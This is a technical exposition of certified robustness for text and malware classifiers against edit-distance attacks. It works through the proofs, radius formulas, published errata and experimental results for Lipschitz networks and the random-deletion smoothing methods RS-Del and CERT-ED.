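Both verdicts can be right because LipsLev gives larger guarantees on most of the small networks designed for it, while smoothing can use a much more accurate model. A fair test would train the same character-level network once for each method and compare the two at the same character distance. The test should include enumeration for short texts and small networks. On SST-2 with p = ∞, enumeration took 2.3 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.6 for *RS-Del*, and showed that 39.68% of sentences were classified correctly and robust at distance 1, nearly twice the share that *RS-Del* certified.

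### Why transformers are harder

Most current text classifiers are transformers, which LipsLev does not cover. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles. First, a tokenizer groups characters into tokens before the network receives them, so a certificate for character edits would need a bound on how many tokens one character edit can change. Second, transformers tend to be inaccurate when they take single characters as input instead. The third obstacle is *attention*, the step in which each position takes a weighted average of information from all the others.

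The weights in that average come from products between the inputs, so the output's sensitivity grows without limit as the inputs grow. The softmax function, which converts the products into weights, does not cause this growth, since Luo and colleagues prove that its constant is only ½. A finite vocabulary keeps the embeddings bounded, so an attention layer that reads them directly has a finite constant for texts of a given length, but that constant may still be too large to use. Edits are also harder to bound for attention than for a convolution. An edited character affects only q outputs of a convolution, whereas an inserted token can receive attention from every position and change every output. The ERP distance adds up those changes, so the effect of a single edit can grow with the length of the text.

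Researchers have built transformers with bounded Lipschitz constants, mostly for images. Brau and colleagues describe some that replace the dot product in attention with a squared distance, though their bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. They also describe LipsFormer, which replaces every part of a transformer with a Lipschitz-continuous counterpart. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) continues this work and cites LipshiFT, a certifiably robust image classifier from 2025. But in October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For text, they describe LipsLev as a first step and mention no successor.

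Size alone does not prevent a classifier from having a bounded Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt, a 2026 image classifier with such a bound, has versions with billions of parameters. It mixes information between positions by shifting entries, which only rearranges them and so cannot enlarge the difference between two images. However, it does not have to handle inputs of different lengths.

Any method of this kind also depends on computing its constants correctly. For p = 1 and p = ∞, the size of a matrix comes from adding up its entries, but for p = 2 it is the largest singular value, which programs often estimate iteratively. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, the standard procedure, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the constant is too small and the certified radius too large. They also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference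 code of GloRo, a Lipschitz method for images. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a distance within which attacks succeeded.

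## Why does random deletion protect against insertions and substitutions too?

*RS-Del* covers the whole Levenshtein ball using only deletion noise. Huang and colleagues make each noisy copy of a sequence by deleting each symbol independently with probability p_del and closing up the gaps. The base classifier labels each of many copies, and the most common label wins. Below, p is short for p_del, and μ is again the confidence, the winning label's expected share of the votes.

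With p = 0.9, a 40-word email shrinks to four words on average, and about one copy in 68 is empty. The base classifier has to label empty copies too. A six-word text produces an empty copy 53% of the time, so at this deletion rate every text of six words or fewer gets whatever label the base classifier gives to an empty text.

Suppose an adversary inserts r words into the email. The noise deletes each inserted word with probability p, so it deletes all r with probability p^r. When that happens, what remains is a random copy of the original email, as if the adversary had done nothing. With p = 0.9, a single inserted word is missing from 90% of the copies, and three inserted words are all missing from 73%.

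### Three short proofs

Let x be the original sequence, x′ the edited one and y the winning label at x. We want a lower bound on μ′, the probability that the base classifier gives the label y to a random copy of x′. We know μ and p, and nothing else about the base classifier.

Suppose the adversary inserts r symbols. With probability p^r the noise deletes them all, and the base classifier then answers y with probability μ. In every other copy at least one inserted symbol survives, and we assume the worst, that the base classifier never answers y. This gives

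μ′ ≥ p^r μ.

For r deletions, we can extend the argument given earlier for words blanked by *Text-CRS*. A share p^r of the copies of x have lost the same r symbols and are distributed exactly like copies of x′. Other labels make up a share 1 − μ of all copies of x, so they make up at most (1 − μ)/p^r of the copies of x′:

μ′ ≥ 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r.

For substitutions, the argument used for masking carries over. If we delete the same positions from both sequences, all the changed symbols disappear with probability p^r and the two copies are identical, so

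μ′ ≥ μ − (1 − p^r) = μ − 1 + p^r.

For p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, the three bounds are:

| Number of edits r | p^r | μ′ after insertions | μ′ after deletions | μ′ after substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.986 | 0.719 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.981 | 0.521 |

The label keeps its majority as long as the bound is above one half. Deletions lower the bound much less than insertions or substitutions do. If x′ differs from x only by deletions, every copy of x′ is also a possible copy of x, so its label already counts towards μ. An inserted or substituted symbol can appear in a copy that could not have come from x, and μ doesn't include the base classifier's label for such a copy.

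Deleting a symbol amounts to masking it and then removing the mask, and removing the mask extends the protection to insertions. Masking fails against the base classifier described earlier that only checks whether the number of entries is even or odd. Under deletion, the number of surviving words is random. For a 40-word text and p = 0.9, it is even with probability 0.50007, so this base classifier's votes split almost equally and never produce a certificate.

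### The longest common subsequence

An adversary can also mix the operations. To cover every mixture at once, Huang and colleagues use a longest common subsequence of x and x′ as a reference point. Call it z, and suppose that x has a symbols outside z and x′ has b. We can then get from x to x′ by deleting a symbols, which leaves z, and inserting b symbols. The deletion bound says that the confidence at z is at least 1 − (1 − μ)/p^a, and the insertion bound multiplies this by p^b:

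μ′ ≥ p^(b−a) (μ − 1 + p^a).

This is the central theorem of *RS-Del*, though the paper's appendix misprints the last plus sign as a minus. *AdaptDel*, which lets the deletion rate vary with the input, gives the same bound when the rate is fixed, apart from a term typically below 10^−7.

The published proof instead matches individual deletion patterns. For "kitten" and "sitting", z is "ittn", and there are 16 ways to choose which of its letters to keep. Each choice corresponds to one pattern in "kitten" that also deletes k and e, and to one in "sitting" that also deletes s, the second i and g. Both patterns leave the same string, so the base classifier gives the same label in both cases.

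The two probabilities in each pair differ by a fixed factor. To leave "itn", for example, the noise must delete three letters from "kitten" and four from "sitting". It keeps three letters in both cases, so the probabilities are p³(1−p)³ and p⁴(1−p)³. The second is p times the first, and this holds for all 16 pairs because "sitting" is one letter longer.

With p = 0.9, the matched patterns of "kitten" have a total probability of p² = 0.81. If μ = 0.99, the unmatched patterns contribute at most 0.19 to μ, so the matched ones contribute at least 0.80. Multiplying by p gives a lower bound of 0.72 for "sitting", since the proof counts every unmatched pattern of "sitting" as a lost vote.

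We can also write the bound in terms of the adversary's edits. If a shortest series of edits from x to x′ has i insertions, d deletions and s substitutions, then

μ′ ≥ p^(i−d) (μ − 1 + p^(s+d)).

Setting any two of the three counts to zero recovers the separate bound for the third. Changing "kitten" to "sitting" takes two substitutions and one insertion, and the formula again gives 0.72. *RS-Del* and *CERT-ED* count the edits from x′ to x, so their number of deletions is i here and their number of insertions is d.

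### The usual argument and why it is hard to use here

Certificates for images usually rely on a stronger argument. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. The lemma identifies which of the base classifiers with confidence μ at x has the lowest confidence at x′. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes that classifier as assigning y to the copies whose probability is high around the clean input "but low around the perturbed" one.

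To find the lowest possible value of μ′, we rank all possible copies by how much more likely they are to come from x than from x′. We assign the label y to copies from the top of the ranking down until their total probability at x reaches μ. The total probability of these copies at x′ is the lowest possible μ′. A base classifier could label copies this way, so we cannot prove a higher value from μ alone. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes this as the tightest certificate available from the prediction probability alone.

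Because the noise for images is Gaussian, the ranking depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction from x to x′, so the worst base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. The calculation is the same for every x′ at the same distance. With two classes, Cohen and colleagues get a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and μ = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

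Random deletion has no such symmetry. The probability that x produces a copy z is

N(x, z) p^(|x|−|z|) (1−p)^|z|,

where N(x, z) is the number of ways to delete symbols from x and leave z. For example, "aab" can produce "ab" in two ways. The ranking depends on the ratio of N(x, z) to N(x′, z), which changes from copy to copy, and two neighbours at the same edit distance can have quite different ratios.

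The Neyman-Pearson approach is difficult here because the number of copies to rank can approach 2^n for a sequence of length n, and the ranking must be repeated for the neighbours in the ball. Huang and colleagues write that the approach "seems insurmountable" because of the geometry of the edit ball. *AdaptDel* gives a more specific reason, that the likelihood of a copy is intractable because many deletion patterns can lead to it. But N(x, z) is easy to compute for any one copy, using a table much like the one for edit distance.

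Masking avoids the problem because the masks show which positions are hidden, so each masked copy can be produced in only one way. The lemma also applies to unordered collections of points. Huang and colleagues cite PointGuard, a 2021 defence for three-dimensional point clouds with a tight certificate against added, removed and changed points.

### How loose is the bound?

Suppose p = 0.9 and the adversary turns "ab" into "ba". The copies of "ab" are "ab" with probability 0.01, "a" and "b" with probability 0.09 each, and the empty word with probability 0.81. The copies of "ba" have the same probabilities, with "ba" in place of "ab". If the base classifier answers y on every copy of "ab", it also answers y on at least 99% of the copies of "ba", which is the best possible bound for this pair.

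| Argument | Guaranteed confidence at "ba" |
|---|---|
| Edit counts, with two substitutions | 0.81 |
| Longest common subsequence | 0.90 |
| Neyman-Pearson | 0.99 |

The subsequence argument loses 0.09 because it can use only one common subsequence. If that subsequence is "a", the argument doesn't count the cases where both words produce "b".

Using edit counts loosens the bound by another 0.09 because the formula treats each substitution as a deletion plus an insertion, which overstates the LCS distance between these two words. In effect, it uses the empty word as the common subsequence instead of "a". The bound is still valid because the argument works for any common subsequence, though the longest one gives the tightest result.

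This second loss does not usually reduce the certified radius for the whole Levenshtein ball, because the ball also contains sequences where the adversary has replaced r symbols with ones not in x. Their longest common subsequence with x is r symbols shorter than x, so the formula is correct for them.

Whether the subsequence argument itself is loose depends on how often words repeat. Suppose the r inserted words occur nowhere in the original text, and the base classifier changes its answer whenever it receives one of them. Then μ′ is exactly p^r μ, so no proof based on μ alone could give a better bound. Similar examples show that the deletion and substitution bounds are exact if every removed word occurs only once in the original text and every new word is absent from it. Most ordinary texts contain several words that occur only once, so for small r a cleverer proof would improve the bounds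 little unless it used more information about the base classifier.

The bound is looser for files with repeated bytes. If a file consists of 1,000 zero bytes, with p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, and one more zero is inserted, the lower bound on μ′ is 0.891. But copies of either file differ only in length, and the lengths have almost the same distribution for 1,000 zeros as for 1,001, so no base classifier could have a confidence below 0.985 on the longer file. An adversary would do better to insert some other byte, but a real executable may already contain all 256 byte values. In that case, some copies that keep the inserted byte could also have come from the original file, and the bound doesn't account for this.

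Huang and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their suggestion that their certificates are tight or nearly so in practice, at least for Hamming distance. They point out that the masking certificate is provably tight and that deletion certified more files than masking in their experiments. But the masking certificate is the best possible one for the masking classifier, which doesn't show how much of the deletion classifier's robustness goes uncertified. They also say that it is unclear how to derive a certificate for random deletion that is both tight and practical to compute.

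At the same rate and confidence, deletion provably guarantees at least as much robustness to substitutions as masking does. For six changed words in a text of 40, the chance that a copy shows none of them is 0.531 if each word is deleted with probability 0.9, and 0.507 if masking leaves exactly four words visible. This advantage comes from treating each word independently instead of fixing the number that survive. Closing the gaps doesn't contribute to it, since masking each word independently would also give 0.531.

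### Why the noise need not imitate the adversary

A classifier does not need random insertions to withstand insertions, or random substitutions to withstand substitutions, because the proofs only require that neighbouring sequences produce similar distributions of randomly edited copies. Huang and colleagues call the opposite view a misconception. Noise that imitates the edits exactly can even be a disadvantage. They cite work on images by Greg Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that matching the noise to the shape of the ball is not the best choice for some norms.

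The ball contains sequences of different lengths, so the noise has to be able to change the length, as *AdaptDel* points out. Random substitutions cannot do this, and they fail against a single insertion for the same reason masking does. Random insertions can change the length, but they rarely hide a deletion because they would have to put the removed word back in the same place. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, a random insertion picks the right word about once in 50,000 attempts. Random deletion doesn't need to restore the missing word, because it can reduce both sequences to a subsequence they share.

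Deletion also makes the copies shorter, so the base classifier has less to process on each of its thousands of runs.

### The certification procedure

Like other smoothing methods, *RS-Del* chooses the label from one batch of copies and computes a lower bound on μ from a second. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies for the first batch and 4,000 for the second, with an error probability α of 0.05. For Levenshtein distance and two classes with equal thresholds, the procedure abstains if the lower bound is below one half. Otherwise, it returns the label and the largest r for which μ − 1 + p^r is at least one half, with the lower bound in place of μ.

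This condition uses the substitution bound because r substitutions give the lowest guarantee of any combination of r edits. The guarantee rises with μ, so it is safe to replace μ with a lower bound. Suppose p = 0.9 and 3,960 of the 4,000 copies get the predicted label, which gives a lower bound on μ of 0.987. The guaranteed confidence is 0.518 after six edits and 0.465 after seven, so the certified radius is 6.

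Anyone implementing this from the published pseudocode should check the rule for abstaining. *RS-Del* lets the operator set a threshold for each class, so that one label can win with less than half of the votes, and the pseudocode abstains when the lower bound is below the predicted class's threshold. With two classes, this is correct if the thresholds add up to 1. But the paper describes its default as setting both to zero, and the rule would then never abstain. The rule should instead abstain unless the lower bound exceeds the cut-off that the paper derives for its certificates, which is one half whenever the two thresholds are equal.

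With more than two classes, requiring a majority is still sound, because a label with more than half of the votes wins however the rest are divided. *CERT-ED* describes *RS-Del* as limited to two classes, but the theorem in *RS-Del* already covers this case. *CERT-ED* adds a comparison with the runner-up, which can give a larger radius. It needs an upper limit on the runner-up's confidence at x′, and we get one by applying the same lower bound to the event that the base classifier answers anything except the runner-up. If μ₂ is the runner-up's confidence at x, its confidence after r substitutions is at most μ₂ + 1 − p^r. The prediction is therefore safe if

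μ − μ₂ > 2(1 − p^r).

Suppose three classes get 70%, 15% and 15% of the votes and p = 0.9. After three substitutions, the winner has at least 42.9% and each of the others has at most 42.1%, so the radius is 3. The majority rule would give a radius of 2. These figures ignore sampling error, which now affects two estimates instead of one. To account for this, Huang and colleagues allow each estimate an error probability of α/2 in *AdaptDel*. They use a separate batch of copies to identify the top two classes and return a radius of 0 if the two batches disagree.

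## How does the certified radius depend on the adversary's operations?

The bound for random deletion applies to one edited sequence x′ at a time, so to certify a radius r we must find the mix of r permitted edits that minimises it. The bound depends only on the numbers of deletions, insertions and substitutions, so we can minimise over these three counts instead of searching every sequence in the ball.

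### The worst mix of edits

If the adversary makes i insertions, d deletions and s substitutions, multiplying out the earlier bound gives

μ′ ≥ p^(i+s) − p^(i−d) (1 − μ).

The first term is the share of copies of x′ in which no new symbol survives. The second is the most that the dissenting votes at x, a share 1 − μ, can contribute to those copies. Each further edit changes the terms as follows:

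| One more | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | unchanged | divided by p |
| insertion | multiplied by p | multiplied by p |
| substitution | multiplied by p | unchanged |

A substitution shrinks the first term as much as an insertion does, but it doesn't shrink the dissent term. Replacing an insertion with a substitution therefore never raises the bound. Replacing a deletion with a substitution multiplies both terms by p, which lowers any positive bound. So r substitutions are the worst case for any adversary who can make them, and all four operation sets that include substitution have the same certified radius, from substitutions alone to the full set of edits that defines the Levenshtein ball.

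Without substitutions, the adversary can split r edits into d deletions and r − d insertions. With u = p^(−d), the bound is p^r (u − (1−μ)u²). This is a downward-opening parabola in u, so it is lowest when the edits are all insertions or all deletions. At a threshold of one half, the label survives r insertions if p^r ≥ 1/(2μ), and r deletions if p^r ≥ 2(1−μ). The insertion condition is at least as strict because 4μ(1−μ) is at most 1, so it determines the radius.

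The table gives the radius for each set of operations that the adversary can use to edit x. Every result is rounded down, and log_p(z) means ln z / ln p. *RS-Del* gives the two-class formulas, where ν is the share of votes the label needs. *CERT-ED* gives the multi-class formulas, where μ₂ is the runner-up's share. The last column uses p = 0.9, μ = 0.99 and ν = 1/2.

| The adversary may | Two classes | Several classes | Example |
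|---|---|---|---|
| delete | log_p((1−μ)/(1−ν)) | log_p(1−μ+μ₂) | 37 |
| insert | log_p(ν/μ) | log_p(1/(1+μ−μ₂)) | 6 |
| delete, insert | log_p(ν/μ) | log_p(1/(1+μ−μ₂)) | 6 |
| substitute | log_p(1+ν−μ) | log_p(1−(μ−μ₂)/2) | 6 |
| delete, substitute | log_p(1+ν−μ) | log_p(1−(μ−μ₂)/2) | 6 |
| insert, substitute | log_p(1+ν−μ) | log_p(1−(μ−μ₂)/2) | 6 |
| delete, insert, substitute | log_p(1+ν−μ) | log_p(1−(μ−μ₂)/2) | 6 |

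With two classes and ν = 1/2, the two forms agree because μ₂ = 1 − μ. For the earlier example of votes split 70%, 15% and 15%, the majority rule certifies 4 deletions, 3 insertions or 2 edits of any kind. The comparison with the runner-up certifies 7 deletions, 4 insertions or 3 edits of any kind.

### Why 37 deletions but only 6 insertions?

When μ = 0.99, dissenting votes make up 1% of the total, and each deletion can increase that share by a factor of at most 1/0.9. The share is at most 49.3% after 37 deletions, but a 38th could raise it to 54.8%. Each insertion can multiply the winning share by as little as 0.9, which leaves at least 52.6% after six insertions but could leave only 47.4% after seven. The radius is larger for deletions because they have to increase the dissenting share about fiftyfold to reverse the label, while insertions only have to roughly halve the winning share.

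Higher confidence therefore helps a great deal against deletions and very little against anything else:

| Confidence μ | Deletions only | Insertions only | Any set with substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 37 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 58 | 6 | 6 |

The asymmetry can help the defender. Suppose again that spammers can add words to a message but not remove any. For a clean message with μ = 0.99, the certificate covers six added words. But a deployed filter measures μ on the message it receives, and the possible originals differ from that message only by deletions. The deletion formula therefore applies, and a received message with μ = 0.99 has a radius of 37.

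The two figures are compatible because a successful attack is visible in the votes. If the original text had a confidence of 0.99 and seven added words reversed its label, the original label still has at least 47% of the votes. The new label has at most 53%, which gives a radius of 0, so the filter would not certify the wrong answer.

### The row labels in the published tables

*RS-Del* and *CERT-ED* count the edits that turn the neighbour into x. Both proofs set the length of x minus the length of the neighbour equal to insertions minus deletions. If the adversary instead starts from x, the insertion-only row gives the radius for deletions alone, and the deletion-only row gives the radius for insertions alone. For the example above, the insertion row in *RS-Del* gives 37 and the deletion row gives 6.

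A small example confirms the direction. Let x be the empty sequence, and let the base classifier label an empty sequence "safe" and any other sequence "unsafe". Every copy of x is empty, so μ = 1. If an adversary inserts r symbols, a copy is empty with probability p^r, so for p = 0.9 the seventh insertion reverses the label. At μ = 1, the published insertion row gives an unlimited radius, which is wrong if the row refers to the adversary's insertions. The deletion row gives the correct radius, 6.

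Zargarbashi and colleagues make this mistake when they apply the *CERT-ED* bounds. Their method replaces the thousands of classifier runs behind each certificate with a test that needs little computation, tuned so that on average it wrongly approves at most a chosen share of inputs. They copy the bounds unchanged but describe the edits as running from the original to the perturbed text. In the small case above, their insertion bound would guarantee a confidence of 1 after one insertion, but the true value is 0.9.

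This affects their results for news topics, where the test approves 70.7% of texts at one insertion and 4.5% at five. To allow for r edits, they multiply the permitted error rate by p^r. This is valid if the adversary deletes r tokens. But an inserted token survives in a fraction 1 − p of the copies, and the test could wrongly approve all of those. At p = 0.9, that alone could produce an error rate of 10%, twice their default limit of 5%. Their guarantee is therefore proven for deletions but not for insertions.

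### The ceiling on the Levenshtein radius

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited Levenshtein radius. Setting μ = 1 and ν = 1/2 leaves the condition p^r ≥ 1/2, so

r ≤ ln 2 / (−ln p).

At this radius, about half of the copies contain none of the adversary's new symbols. For text, no proof based on μ alone can certify a larger radius, because the adversary can always choose words that don't occur in the original.

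The ceiling on the certified radius doesn't depend on the classifier or the length of the input. When the deletion rate p is close to 1, the ceiling is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the share of symbols that survive doubles the ceiling. Certifying 128 edits requires a deletion rate of at least 99.46%.

In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues report median certified radii for Sleipnir2, a collection of malicious and harmless Windows programs. The medians are at or just below the ceiling at every deletion rate:

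| Deletion rate | Ceiling before rounding | Largest possible radius, bytes | Reported median, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.58 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 13.51 | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 22.76 | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 68.97 | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 138.28 | 138 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 692.80 | 692 | 688 |

At least half of the files therefore get nearly unanimous votes, so the chosen deletion rate almost entirely determines their radius. A higher median in this table is not evidence of a better base classifier. The classifier contributes by staying accurate on the few bytes that survive deletion, which the median radius doesn't measure.

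### What more samples can add

The missing byte at 99.5% comes from sampling. Even if all 4,000 of Huang and colleagues' votes agree, the lower bound on μ is 0.99925, which gives a radius of 137.98 before rounding down. Reaching 138 would take about 4,230 unanimous votes. At 99.9%, the median of 688 corresponds to three or four dissenting votes out of 4,000.

For the Levenshtein radius, extra samples soon stop helping. At p = 0.9, 94 unanimous votes already give the maximum of 6. Against an adversary who only deletes, there is no such ceiling, because the radius grows without limit as the possible dissent 1 − μ approaches zero. The number of samples limits how small we can show that dissent to be. These are the radii for p = 0.9 and α = 0.05 when every vote agrees:

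| Samples | Deletions only | Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 6 |
| 4,000 | 61 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 92 | 6 |

Doubling the number of samples roughly halves the upper bound on dissent, which adds ln 2/(−ln p), or about 6.6 deletions, to the certified radius. This increase equals the Levenshtein ceiling.

For a 40-word text, a deletion radius of 61 means that no set of deletions changes its label, even if the adversary removes every word. This is possible only if the empty text has the same label. If the base classifier gives the empty text a different label, μ is at most 0.985, because about 1.5% of the copies of a 40-word text are empty. The deletion radius is then at most 33, however many samples we draw. With two classes, this limit always applies to one of them, since the empty text can have only one label.

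### Moving the decision threshold

So far each label has needed half of the votes. In malware detection, attackers have a strong reason to make a malicious file look harmless and little reason to do the reverse. This is the purpose of the class thresholds in *RS-Del*. The smoothed classifier subtracts a threshold η from each class's share of the votes before comparing them. With two classes, the malicious label wins if its share is above

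ν = (1 + η_malicious − η_benign)/2,

and the benign label wins if its own share is above 1 − ν. If the two thresholds add up to 1, ν is simply η_malicious.

Lowering ν makes the malicious label harder to remove. With unanimous votes, the certified radius can reach R₁ = ln(1/ν)/(−ln p) for the malicious label and R₀ = ln(1/(1−ν))/(−ln p) for the benign label, before rounding. These limits satisfy p^R₁ + p^R₀ = 1, so increasing one decreases the other.

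Huang and colleagues tried several thresholds on Sleipnir2 with a deletion rate of 99.5%. For each threshold, they adjusted the base classifier so that the smoothed classifier still flagged 0.5% of harmless files.

| ν | Malicious files, largest possible radius | Malicious files, median | Benign files, largest possible radius | Benign files, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 | 137 | 138 | 137 |
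| 10% | 459 | 455 | 21 | 20 |
| 5% | 597 | 578 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 918 | 582 | 2 | 1 |

Lowering ν from 50% to 5% roughly quadruples the median certified radius for malicious files but reduces the median for benign files from 137 to 10. Lowering ν further brings almost no benefit. At 0.5%, the median for malicious files drops to 506, although the largest possible radius rises to 1,057.

The condition for the Levenshtein radius is p^r ≥ ν + (1 − μ), so a rise in the share of dissenting votes, 1 − μ, can offset the gain from lowering ν. When ν is very small, dissent largely determines the radius. Working backwards from the medians gives an upper estimate of dissent of about 0.2% at ν = 10%, 0.5% at 5%, 4.4% at 1% and 7.4% at 0.5%. Dissent probably rises because of the adjustment to the base classifier. If a few malicious votes are enough to flag a file, the base classifier has to label fewer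 copies malicious to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and it then misses more copies of the truly malicious files.

For more than two classes, *RS-Del* gives separate formulas for ν that are stricter than necessary. No other class can have more than 1 − μ′ of the votes, so the two-class formula is enough if we replace η_benign with the lowest threshold among the other classes.

A low threshold also makes one row of the *RS-Del* table wrong. For an adversary who can insert and delete but not substitute, the published radius is log_p(ν/μ), the limit for insertions. This is correct if ν is at least 1/2 or μ is at least 1 − ν. Otherwise, the limit for deletions can be smaller. Suppose p = 0.9, ν = 0.05, and a file contains exactly 15 bytes with a particular value. The base classifier answers "malicious" exactly when at least one of them survives the random deletions, so μ = 1 − 0.9^15, or about 0.794.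 The published formula gives a radius of 26, but an adversary can remove every malicious vote by deleting those 15 bytes.

For a low threshold and an adversary limited to insertions and deletions, the correct radius is the smaller of the deletion-only and insertion-only values, so finding it requires computing both. Here it is 14.

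## What has been certified for malware detectors?

To get past a *static* detector, which reads a file without running it, malware authors add, overwrite or move bytes in ways that leave the program working, often changing the file's length. Any such change is a combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance also roughly tracks the attacker's effort, because many evasion methods repeat small local edits. The Levenshtein ball around a file also contains many files that would crash if run. Having to cover these files makes a certificate harder to obtain but no less valid.

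### The *RS-Del* experiments

Huang and colleagues applied random deletion to MalConv, a 2018 convolutional network that reads the raw bytes of an executable in 500-byte windows. They cut each file to its first 2 MB. Truncation does not weaken the Levenshtein certificate. An inserted byte may push another off the end, which makes one insertion plus one deletion, but the proof gives that pair the same bound as one substitution.

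They used two collections of Windows programs, each about half malicious:

- Sleipnir2 has 69,524 files, 13,904 of them for testing. The malware comes from a public repository and the harmless files from a Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages installed.
- VTFeed has 278,316 files, 27,832 of them for testing, from two weeks of uploads in 2020 to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it and as harmless if none did. The collection leaves out everything in between, which a deployed detector would also have to judge.

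The two baselines were MalConv without smoothing and MalConv smoothed by masking, which certifies robustness only to substitutions. For the certification experiments, every detector was adjusted to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

| Dataset | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius, bytes | Median radius as a share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | no smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
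| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 0.0023% |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 0.0052% |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 0.0093% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 0.0262% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.0555% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.2269% |
| VTFeed | no smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 0.0045% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 0.0122% |

The main result is in the 99.5% row, where the smoothed detector correctly classifies 91% of Sleipnir2 test files and certifies them at a radius of 128 bytes. Its clean accuracy is only 2.4 points below the unsmoothed network's, but the loss is mostly on malware. It misses 6.8% of malicious files, compared with 1.8% without smoothing.

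The network surprisingly still works when almost all of a file is deleted. Judging by the medians, a typical Sleipnir2 file is about 250 KB, and a 99.5% deletion rate leaves about 1,250 scattered bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that some signals survive deletion, such as file size and the frequencies of different bytes. Together, 1,000 copies include about 99% of the file's bytes at a 99.5% deletion rate but only 63% at 99.9%, where Huang and colleagues say they still contain almost the whole file. In any case, the base classifier labels each copy separately. At 99.9%, a typical copy has about 250 bytes, half of one MalConv window, which may be why accuracy drops so sharply.

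VTFeed is the larger and harder dataset, and smoothing reduces accuracy much more on it. Huang and colleagues did not try rates above 99% on VTFeed because its terms of use did not allow it on their computing cluster. As a result, no VTFeed file has a certified radius above 68 bytes, and there is no VTFeed result comparable to the 91% figure.

Deletion performed better than masking at every radius when the two rates were equal, even though the comparison counted only substitutions. Training may explain part of the gap, because masked files consist almost entirely of the mask symbol. The network learned from them more slowly and less well, even after Huang and colleagues adjusted the training. At a rate of 99%, one pass through the training data took 1,788 seconds with masking and 329 seconds with deletion.

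Lowering the threshold for a malicious verdict raised the median certified radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes and left the share of missed malware at around 7%.

Each certificate takes 5,000 runs of the network. At a 95% deletion rate, the Sleipnir2 test set took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file. The unsmoothed network took five minutes for the whole set. VTFeed took 500 hours at a 97% deletion rate. Most of this time is probably avoidable, since Huang and colleagues describe their code as unoptimized. In a separate timing test on a 1 MB file, making 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds and running the network on them took 0.04 seconds.

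### What does a radius of 128 bytes protect against?

To put the radius in perspective, Huang and colleagues ran a published set of rules for YARA, a widely used tool that flags files containing specified patterns, on a sample of VTFeed files. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could prevent most of these matches with fewer than 128 edits each.

This shows that small edits matter for pattern matching, but it is weaker evidence about the certified detector. A file may match several rules, and the attacker would have to evade all of them. The comparison also combines two datasets. The YARA matches come from VTFeed, where the largest certified radius was 68 bytes.

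The tests against published attacks are more informative. Huang and colleagues ran six tests using five attacks, one of them in two settings. In a *white-box* setting the attacker can inspect the model, and in a *black-box* setting the attacker sees only its scores. The table gives the percentage of detected malware files that each attack got past the detector, using the best of five attempts per file.

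| Attack and setting | Median edit distance | Sleipnir2, unsmoothed | Sleipnir2, *RS-Del* | VTFeed, unsmoothed | VTFeed, *RS-Del* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField, black-box | 17 bytes | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| HDOS, black-box | 58 bytes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disp, black-box | 17.2 KB | 0.8 | 0 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Disp, white-box | 17.2 KB | 73.8 | 56.7 | 94.1 | 74.5 |
| Slack, white-box | 34.7 KB | 57.9 | 85.3 | 96.0 | 43.9 |
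| GAMMA, black-box | 2.1 MB | 99.2 | 54.1 | 76.2 | 100 |

*RS-Del* did at least as well as the unsmoothed network against four of the six attacks on both datasets, but only one of those four, the white-box Disp attack, was a serious threat to the unsmoothed network. Disp still succeeded against *RS-Del* more than half the time. Of the other three, one never succeeded against either detector, and two worked rarely or only sometimes on the unsmoothed network. Slack did better against *RS-Del* than against the unsmoothed network on Sleipnir2, as did GAMMA on VTFeed.

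Even the 54.1% figure for GAMMA on Sleipnir2 overstates the robustness of *RS-Del*, because GAMMA searched poorly when it attacked *RS-Del* directly. When Huang and colleagues gave *RS-Del* the files that GAMMA had produced against the unsmoothed network, 99.6% evaded detection.

In these experiments, the dangerous attacks made changes too large to certify against. The four tests with changes of 17 KB or more are far outside any certified radius. These tests used a deletion rate of 97%, where no radius can exceed 22 bytes, so the typical HDOS change was also too large. At 99.5%, the certificate would cover typical HField and HDOS changes, but those two attacks hardly ever beat the unsmoothed network.

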